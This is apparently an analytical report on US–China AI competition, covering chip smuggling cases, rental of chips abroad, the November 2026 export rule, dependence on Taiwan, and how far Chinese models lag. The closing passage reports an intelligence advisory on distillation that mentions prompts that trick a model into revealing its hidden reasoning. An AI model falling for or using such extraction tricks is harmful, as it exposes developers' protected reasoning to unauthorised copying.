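| Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, at least $510 million of them traced to China |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer | October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers |
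| Smuggling ring in Texas | 2025 | $160 million of chips |
| Nine people in Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 servers exported, 74 of which reached China |

The defendants in the Supermicro and Earthmade cases haven't been convicted. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two Supermicro figures, $2.5 billion and $510 million, and smuggling estimates depend on which one is used. The full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 141,000 H100e, half the total in Epoch's list of allegations, while the $510 million corresponds to only about 29,000. Epoch assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China, because the indictment says the intermediary sent most of its servers on.

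The Taiwanese case is much smaller. Its 74 servers, at the usual eight chips each, hold about 600 chips worth roughly $40 million. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a study by the nonprofit C4ADS that found $13.4 million of restricted chips in three years of public shipping data. The study counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

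Fines alone may not deter smugglers, though prison is presumably a stronger deterrent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. It did so in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking machines it had shipped to China. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the authorities caught a quarter of sales and always imposed the maximum, the average fine would be half of a sale's value, which would barely cancel the markup at the low end of that range.

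### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company and a former Nvidia partner. By Bloomberg's count, which Epoch cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e. They may have gone to China, but Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

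DonanımHaber's *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir* summarises an allegation by The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 chips, worth $7.5 billion, to China. That is over 100,000 more than Bloomberg counted Megaspeed importing in total, so if the allegation is correct, other companies or later shipments must have been involved.

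Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the Commerce Department raised questions about the company. Washington recently put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. Jensen Huang has maintained that he didn't believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China and that Nvidia followed the law.

On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about Megaspeed, smuggling and his undisclosed relationship with the same former executive. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about smuggling and about having counted all of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang had previously insisted that AI servers were too big to smuggle, but PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he now believes smuggling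 is happening. He again said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

### Three million dies from TSMC

In the largest known failure of the controls, TSMC made roughly 3 million logic dies for Huawei after an intermediary ordered them. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies. If three quarters of the packages worked, the dies would be enough for about 1.1 million 910Cs, or 870,000 H100e, which is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips.

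This also changes the meaning of "Chinese companies' own chips" in ChinaTalk's count. That category includes about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one logic die each, and 650,000 910Cs. With the same packaging losses, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies for them. TSMC could therefore have supplied the dies for every Ascend in the count. SMIC made some of them too, so TSMC's true share is lower, but much of China's "domestic" computing power at the end of 2025 came from chips with Taiwanese logic dies and South Korean memory.

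A new US rule from November 2026 is meant to prevent a repeat. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced dies were for restricted AI chips. The rule removes two ways around this presumption when a designer from China or one of several other countries lacks US approval. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that, as a side effect, Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption.

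### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have had a legal way to use chips they aren't allowed to buy. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive advanced chips, whatever country the subsidiary is in. But until November, the subsidiary could generally rent those chips from a non-Chinese owner without a licence.

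Chinese companies have made wide use of advanced chips located abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Shanghai startup INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

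*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the total between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is the sum of deals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American labs use leaves 11 million. Further deductions for buyers that Epoch AI doesn't identify leave about 9 million that could be available to rent. King thinks the true figure is near the bottom of the range. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million comes from a simulation of known and suspected clusters, the most uncertain of which is one that ByteDance and Oracle share in Johor, Malaysia.

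Chinese labs seem able to use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. The heavy traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and a lab in Shenzhen only has to send in the data and get the finished model back. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained leading models in Southeast Asia. Delay would matter if a lab tried to spread one run over many small rentals, and Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

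The main weakness of renting is that someone else controls the chips. The owner can cut off a customer, and Washington can pressure the owner. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn from what Chinese companies do on American clouds, which has been one argument for not restricting the practice.

### The November 2026 rule

The United States now restricts the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) announced an interim final rule on November 16 that took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power.

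The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that earlier controls applied to single chips. That is about 760 H100s or roughly 300 B200s. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster is over seven times the limit, and Tencent's Japanese deal is about 50 times the limit. Sites that share work count as one. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

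The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. American companies that report their shipments every month are exempt from this licence requirement, but not from the separate limit on serving Chinese customers. Holland & Knight say chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party has prior approval.

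How much computing power China loses depends mostly on BIS, which will judge applications case by case. The rule also leaves some gaps:

- It exempts computing power that is used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products. ByteDance could presumably keep many of its rented chips for this, but would have to keep other AI work off them.
- It governs exports and transfers abroad. Chips that never leave the United States seem to be outside its reach, and Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese customers towards American ones.

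BIS also says that some rentals were already illegal. In its view, the older controls covered chips shipped for a Chinese company that would remotely use more than half of a data center's computing power, and it has told violators to come forward. This contradicts Tan, who wrote in May that renting was "perfectly legal", and it could create legal risk for companies that built large clusters for a single Chinese customer.

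The first effects came quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to GZERO Media. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use.

### The H20 and the H200

Licensed sales have stalled because both Washington and Beijing have to agree to them. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

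Much the same happened with the stronger H200. President Trump agreed to sales in December 2025, and a January 2026 rule replaced the previous policy with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that sales won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also caps shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States, and King reports a further limit of 75,000 chips per customer. The US government takes 25% of the revenue.

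Beijing generally discourages companies from buying American chips, but in 2026 it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. If each bought 75,000 H200s, together they would get 225,000 H100e, about a quarter of Huawei's output this year. There is little sign that they have received anything close to that.

Tan suggests renting is one reason for Beijing's lack of interest in the H200, since Chinese labs could already use better chips abroad. If so, the November rule may make the H200 more attractive. Beijing is less strict about smuggled chips than about legal imports. Tom's Hardware cites several reports that officials often ignore the grey market, and selling restricted Nvidia chips isn't a crime in China.

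### Is Nvidia's share zero or a third?

In the first half of 2026, 678,000 Nvidia chips were shipped to China, a third of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Baptista and Pan's Reuters report, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that the controls have cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to zero.

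IDC didn't say which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether it included smuggled ones. Smuggling probably can't explain most of them. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or 140,000 every six months, and the rate would have had to be almost five times that. Large H200 deliveries don't fit the other evidence either. The most likely explanation is that IDC's figure includes many weaker Nvidia products that need no licence, and perhaps older stock, while Huang means new sales of Nvidia's main AI chips. Both claims could then be roughly true.

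The kind of chip matters more than the number. The 678,000 chips would equal about 100,000 H100e if they all had the arithmetic speed of an H20, and 1.7 million if they were all B200s. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the same period, or about 340,000 H100e at this year's average. Nvidia can therefore lead in units while Huawei leads in computing power, and this is probably the case.

### What the foreign chips add in 2026

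At the end of 2025, China had about three times as much computing power as its own companies had supplied, with foreign chips making up the rest. Foreign chips will probably account for a smaller share of the computing power China adds in 2026. If Huawei again accounts for about three quarters of domestic computing power, Chinese companies will make about 1.16 million H100e this year. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 480,000. H200 sales might add up to 225,000, and weaker Nvidia chips perhaps another 100,000. Together, these sources would add 40% to 70% to the domestic figure.

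Nvidia's output this year is about 20 times what Chinese companies make. Counting the foreign chips that enter China reduces the ratio to between 12 and 14. The ratio would fall to about 5 if Washington and Beijing both allowed the 3 million H200s that McGuire considered. China would then get 3 million H100e in one year, more than its stock at the end of 2025. This assumes that the imports wouldn't displace Chinese chips, as the Institute for Progress expects.

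Losing access to rented chips could reduce the total just as fast. If BIS refused most licences, Chinese companies could lose access to about a million H100e in February, nearly as much as China's chipmakers produce in a year. Some of that work would probably move to American data centers, smuggled chips or Huawei chips, but Huawei has none to spare.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering bills aimed at each of the three channels. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include location verification and companies to report chips that go missing. This would help most against smuggling. It wouldn't help with chips already in China, and a rented chip in Malaysia would pass the check because it is in its permitted location. Nvidia has said it is developing its own location software.

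The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. It would mainly affect licences like those for the H200, which the president can now approve alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026.

The Remote Access Security Act would count remote use of a chip as an export, giving BIS clear authority over chip rentals, including those in data centers in the United States. The House has passed it, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate. The November rule already does part of what the act would do, but a later administration could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

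None of the three appears to have become law by the December hearing. Warren said at the hearing that Huang had successfully lobbied to keep chip restrictions out of last year's defense bill, and that senators were trying again this year.

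## The lead's dependence on Taiwan, South Korea and Chinese materials

Nvidia's chips count as American because Nvidia designs them in the United States, but companies elsewhere do nearly all the manufacturing. Taiwan has roughly 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026), and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging there. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. TSMC's EUV machines come from ASML in the Netherlands.

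Without its allies, the United States is about level with China in chip manufacturing. Rhodium Group scores countries from 0 to 4 on their market share in chipmaking equipment, materials and fabrication. The United States gets 0.7 and China 0.6, while America's allies together get 2.5. The score leaves out chip design, where the United States is strongest.

Losing South Korea would hurt less than losing Taiwan. If Micron's 15% share were the only HBM left and Nvidia's output fell in proportion, Nvidia would still make about 3.5 million H100e a year at 2026 rates, three times as much as all Chinese companies together. Losing Taiwan would leave almost no production until plants in Arizona can produce finished chips.

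### What TSMC can make in Arizona

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 plants in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The dates below come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), except the packaging dates, which come from 정's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*, a Korean report on a Reuters interview with a TSMC executive.

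| Arizona plant | Makes | Production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's first factory | 4 nm logic | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC's second factory | 3 nm logic | Second half of 2027 |
| TSMC's third factory | 2 nm and 1.6 nm logic | By the end of the decade |
| Amkor's packaging plant | Finished chips | Early 2028 |
| TSMC's packaging plant | Finished chips | Before 2029 |

TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona factory in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) says equipment will be moved in during the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year before volume production. The third factory should get its equipment in September 2027 and, at the same pace, could be producing in late 2028, sooner than TSMC has promised. Arizona should therefore be able to make the logic dies for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips in 2028, but probably not many for Feynman, which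 needs the 1.6 nm process.

Nvidia needs about 25,000 wafers a month to make all 5.9 million of its 2026 chips, assuming 60% of the dies work. Each of its current chips has two logic dies of around 800 mm², and about 65 of these dies fit on a wafer. TSMC expects its Arizona site to produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, but Nvidia has to share them with AMD and with Apple, which is getting more than 100 million chips from Arizona this year.

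Packaging is a bigger problem. TSMC still sends much of its Arizona output to Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts TSMC's capacity for the kind of packaging AI chips use at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, about five times the level two years earlier. The first packaging plants in Arizona are unlikely to have more than a fraction of that capacity in 2028.

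TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once the site is complete (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*). Investors cited by TrendForce expect Arizona to reach that share by 2030, which looks optimistic because only the third factory there has a published date for those processes. TSMC is also planning 13 more plants in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026). Its workforce is concentrated in Taiwan too, with 87% of employees working there, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*.

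### A blockade or war over Taiwan

China could cut off Taiwan's chips without invading. Inspections and restricted zones might be enough to drive away insurers and shipping companies, according to Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot*. CSIS has run 26 war games on a blockade, with scenarios ranging from a blockade by Chinese non-military forces to a war in which the United States attacks the Chinese mainland (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). For chip supply, the main difference is how long the interruption lasts. TSMC could restart undamaged factories within months of a blockade ending, but replacing destroyed ones would take years.

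In 2027, either event would stop nearly all new American supply. No other company has spare capacity to take over. CNAS (2026) reports that industry leaders already call chip manufacturing the bottleneck in peacetime, and a Broadcom executive said that TSMC was reaching its limits. Samsung also makes advanced logic chips, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Samsung's process and test them.

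China would also lose supply. The Nvidia chips it smuggles in or buys under license come from the same Taiwanese factories, and foreign owners would presumably stop renting chips to Chinese companies. Chinese factories could keep making about 1.2 million H100e a year, at least until their foreign machines began to fail. Capturing TSMC's factories intact wouldn't help much at first, because they depend on machines, parts and materials from countries that would probably stop supplying them.

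China would therefore go from making about a twentieth as much new computing power as Nvidia to making more than all American companies combined. By 2030, Nvidia could still make more than Huawei during a blockade. If Arizona really had 30% of advanced capacity, with packaging to match, and Nvidia's normal output were still the 100 million H100e a year that Epoch AI expects for 2028, a blockade would leave about 30 million a year. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million even in Epoch's very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory.

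### A year without new chips

The stock of installed chips would change much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American buyers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If American companies buy 70% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they will have about 30 million by the end of the year, not counting new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 1.8 million at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips. Domestic production, smuggling and imports should double that to about 3.6 million.

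Suppose supply from Taiwan stops for all of 2027. The ratio at the end of the year is

ratio = U(1 − r) ÷ [C(1 − r) + c]

where U and C are the American and Chinese stocks at the start, r is the share of chips that retire in a year, and c is what Chinese factories add. An average chip lifetime of six years means that r is about one sixth.

| | American stock (million H100e) | Chinese stock (million H100e) | Ratio |
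| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | 30 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| End of 2027, normal supply | 59 | 4.8 | 12 |
| End of 2027, nothing from Taiwan | 25 | 4.2 | 6 |
| End of 2027, no new chips on either side | 25 | 3.0 | 8.3 |

The normal case assumes that Nvidia's output grows to 48 million H100e in 2027, on its way to Epoch's 2028 figure, and that China adds 1.8 million again. A lost year would cut the ratio of American to Chinese installed computing power by less than a third from its level at the start of the year, but leave it at half its level in the normal case. American companies would get about 34 million fewer H100e, which is more than they owned when the year began.

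Chip lifetime hardly affects the one-year result, because retirements shrink both stocks by the same proportion. The ratio falls to 5.8 with an average life of four years and to 6.3 with no retirements. The big cloud companies write off their chips over six years, though SiliconANGLE, in *Resetting GPU depreciation*, expects them to move towards five. Chips can physically last longer. Goedecke notes that Google has TPUs still running after eight years, and that Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. ornncompute, in *On GPU Depreciation*, finds that Microsoft kept some older Nvidia chips for seven to nine years.

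Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that companies short of power may scrap working chips sooner, because newer ones earn more from the same electricity. But in a blockade, owners couldn't get newer chips, so they would have good reason to keep old ones running.

A longer interruption would do more damage. If Chinese output stayed at 1.2 million H100e a year, the American advantage would fall to 2.7 times after four years, and China would catch up in the ninth year. If Chinese memory production grew as fast as in Epoch's optimistic scenario, China could pass the United States in 2030. Such growth would be hard to achieve during a war that cut off the foreign machines needed for the expansion.

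### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has less drastic ways to pressure the supply chain. In 2023 it began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. It put seven rare earths under export controls in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October. Under the October rules, a magnet made anywhere, or a product containing one, could need a Chinese licence if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of its content.

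China suspended its December 2024 metals ban and its October rare-earth rules after a trade truce in November 2025. It has since extended the suspension of the rare-earth rules to January 10, 2027 (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*) and the suspension of the metals ban to January 27. General licensing requirements and a ban on exports for American military use remain, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

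The controls sharply raised gallium prices and set off a scramble for other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. American buyers had few alternatives because China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium. The controls also gave Beijing bargaining power. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says they helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

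There is little sign that China's export controls reduced the supply of AI chips. The ban on exports to the United States was in force for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year. This isn't surprising, because AI logic dies are made mostly of silicon, and the ban didn't apply to Taiwan or South Korea. But the growth in 2025 is a weak test of the October rules, because they extend to products made in any country and China suspended them almost immediately.

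A wider cutoff would probably disrupt data centers and new chip factories before it reduced the output of existing factories. Germanium is used in the cores of optical fibres, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. Rhodium estimates that China accounts for about 79% of germanium production. Data centers also already depend on Chinese-made transformers. Chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets, and mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop. Existing factories could keep running while their machines lasted, but building more would be harder.

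### Disagreement over chipmaking machines

The United States also needs its allies to keep restricting China. The MATCH Act, which Congress was considering in August for its annual defense bill, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in Chinese factories or selling spare parts for them. These machines, mainly ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's deposition and etching tools, would gradually wear out without maintenance. SMIC and CXMT would suffer most. The flash-memory maker YMTC would suffer less because it reportedly gets more than half of its tools from Chinese suppliers.

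If the allies refused to cooperate, Chinese factories could keep expanding with foreign machines. Most forecasts already assume this, so they would change little. It would matter far more if the Netherlands sold China EUV machines, because China is years from making its own equivalent. SMIC could then make much denser chips, but it would need time to start volume production. Even TSMC, with years of EUV experience, needs about a year to get there after moving equipment into its second Arizona factory. SMIC would take longer, so the American lead wouldn't disappear suddenly.

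China could retaliate against tighter controls by restricting exports of tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which toolmakers need. It has also threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, saying the rule violated the understandings between Trump and Xi.

### Whether dependence prevents a crisis

The best argument against expecting any of this is that it would hurt everyone involved. Invezz cites Bloomberg's estimate that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy up to $10 trillion in its first year. In the trade war, Washington backed down and Beijing suspended its broadest mineral controls. People have long called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because China would damage its own economy by attacking.

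Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that export controls weaken the protection Taiwan gets from making chips that other countries need. If China can buy fewer Taiwanese chips, it loses less when production stops, while the United States still loses its main source. They add that chip production in Arizona gives Beijing a reason to act early, before American factories can replace Taiwanese ones. Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* also argues that moving production to America could make Taiwan less valuable to defend. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues instead that Taiwanese investment in the United States could strengthen the shield by bringing the two countries' AI industries closer together. Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of such investment in January 2026.

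An attack on Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave American companies with the ones they already have, which makes an early attack less attractive than Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest. American companies would still be well ahead after a year without Taiwanese chips, and China would have lost its own foreign supply. An attack would make more sense to leaders who expected the next few years of AI development to be decisive and cared most about stopping American growth. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that Beijing is convinced of this, and they expect politics to matter more than chips in any decision about Taiwan. Xi has told the military to be ready to invade by 2027, but a weak economy and doubts about the military's readiness give him reasons to wait.

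## How far more computing power means more capable AI

More computing power makes better AI models, but with steeply diminishing returns. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power behind a model, so going from 10 units to 100 brings about as much improvement as going from 1 to 10. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power is one such step behind. If the rival takes a step of that size every year, the country is a year behind. In general,

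lag in years = log(R) ÷ log(g)

R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which effective computing power grows each year. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, which is a common rule of thumb, g is about 9. If we round g to 10, a tenfold gap in computing power is a lag of 12 months, a 25-fold gap is 17 months, and a 100-fold gap is 24 months.

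The formula assumes that both sides learn of new algorithms at the same time and use their chips equally well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. That should put each of them more than a year behind. Most measured lags are shorter, apparently both because something else is helping Chinese labs and because the measurements are missing something.

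### One model or millions of copies

Training one leading model takes only a fraction of a big lab's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many of them or try many new designs.

Labs spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch. Training has also shifted from pre-training (learning to predict huge amounts of text) towards post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share will rise from 5% to 55%. A lab that matches the leader's pre-training run therefore matches a small and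 shrinking part of what the leader does.

Running a finished model is another exception to the logarithmic relationship, because twice as many chips can serve twice as many users or run twice as many AI agents. RAND describes agents as virtual employees and says the United States could field roughly ten times as many as China. Its estimates of the two countries' shares of computing power, 77% and 12%, imply about six times as many. With either ratio, the gap in computing power sets back the quality of China's best model by less than a year, but leaves China with at most about a sixth as many agents as the United States.

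### How many months behind

Several sources measure the gap between American and Chinese models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, ran its own tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers hacking skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), compares two indexes for Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced in July. Most of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

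| Source | Models | Measure | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Its own set of tests | 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
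| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same model, so the choice of benchmark can change the answer by a factor of three or more. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese labs are good at both. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline partly on tests of front-end coding, in which Kimi K3 beat the best public American models. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking.

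Measuring the gap in percentages can mislead even more than measuring it in months. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). The 3% is the difference between a Chinese score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test and an American score of 83.4. Scores this high leave little room for differences in ability to show. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concluded that the gap had closed almost completely, but warned of growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

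Comparing public models by release date also makes Chinese labs look closer to American ones than they are, because it ignores how long each lab holds a finished model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, selected partners got it in April, and a related public model, Fable 5, followed in June. Scaling01 therefore also estimated when Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview. The trends pointed to late December for the fastest two labs, almost nine months after the April release and about ten months after Anthropic's staff got it.

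A lag of the same length also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that frontier AI capabilities have advanced almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before. A seven-month lag now covers about as much progress as a 13-month lag did then.

The evidence best fits a gap of four to nine months between released American and Chinese models, and a somewhat longer one if we count the models American labs use internally. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months as of late November. I put little weight on claims of parity because they rest on narrow tests or developers' own figures. For example, V4 looked better in DeepSeek's technical report than in CAISI's private tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

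### Better algorithms reach both sides

A lab with few chips could catch up by using them more cleverly. DeepSeek has invented methods that other labs have adopted, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for ways to use less computing power. According to Interconnects, Z.ai is probably far more efficient with its computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by doing more post-training on a model it already had, and GLM-5.3 matches leading American models on several coding benchmarks. It has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Kimi K3.

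Epoch doubts that labs with fewer chips will generally find improvements faster. Researchers need chips to test whether an idea works at scale, and some of the best ideas save more computing power in large runs than in small ones. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed the modern Transformer-based language model, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models.

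Copying a new kind of AI model is easier than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's computing power, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

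If every lab learns the same technique, a tenfold gap in computing power is still tenfold. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that open publication lets Chinese labs work close to the frontier despite having few chips. But American labs can read the same papers and study the same models. Leaks help the follower more than the leader only because the follower has more to learn. The follower must still train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

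*Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that a talent advantage of two to four times would barely help China. It modelled a thousandfold increase, provided by AI, in a lab's supply of top researchers, and found that progress would speed up only 25 times because the researchers would be waiting for chips. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion. If the same relationship held at smaller scales, four times the talent would make progress almost twice as fast (4 to the power of 0.47), and the gain could be larger because bottlenecks usually matter less at first. A stronger argument is that China doesn't seem to have such an advantage. Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, and that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

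### How much distillation helps

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can close a gap that shared algorithms can't, because it helps only the follower. It is common in the industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. AI models on an "industrial scale". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' advisory calls distillation "the core" of how these companies develop AI, "not merely a supplement". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes the alleged methods, including fake accounts, resellers that strip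 out identifying data, and prompts that trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. The agencies say Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but don't claim it ordered them.

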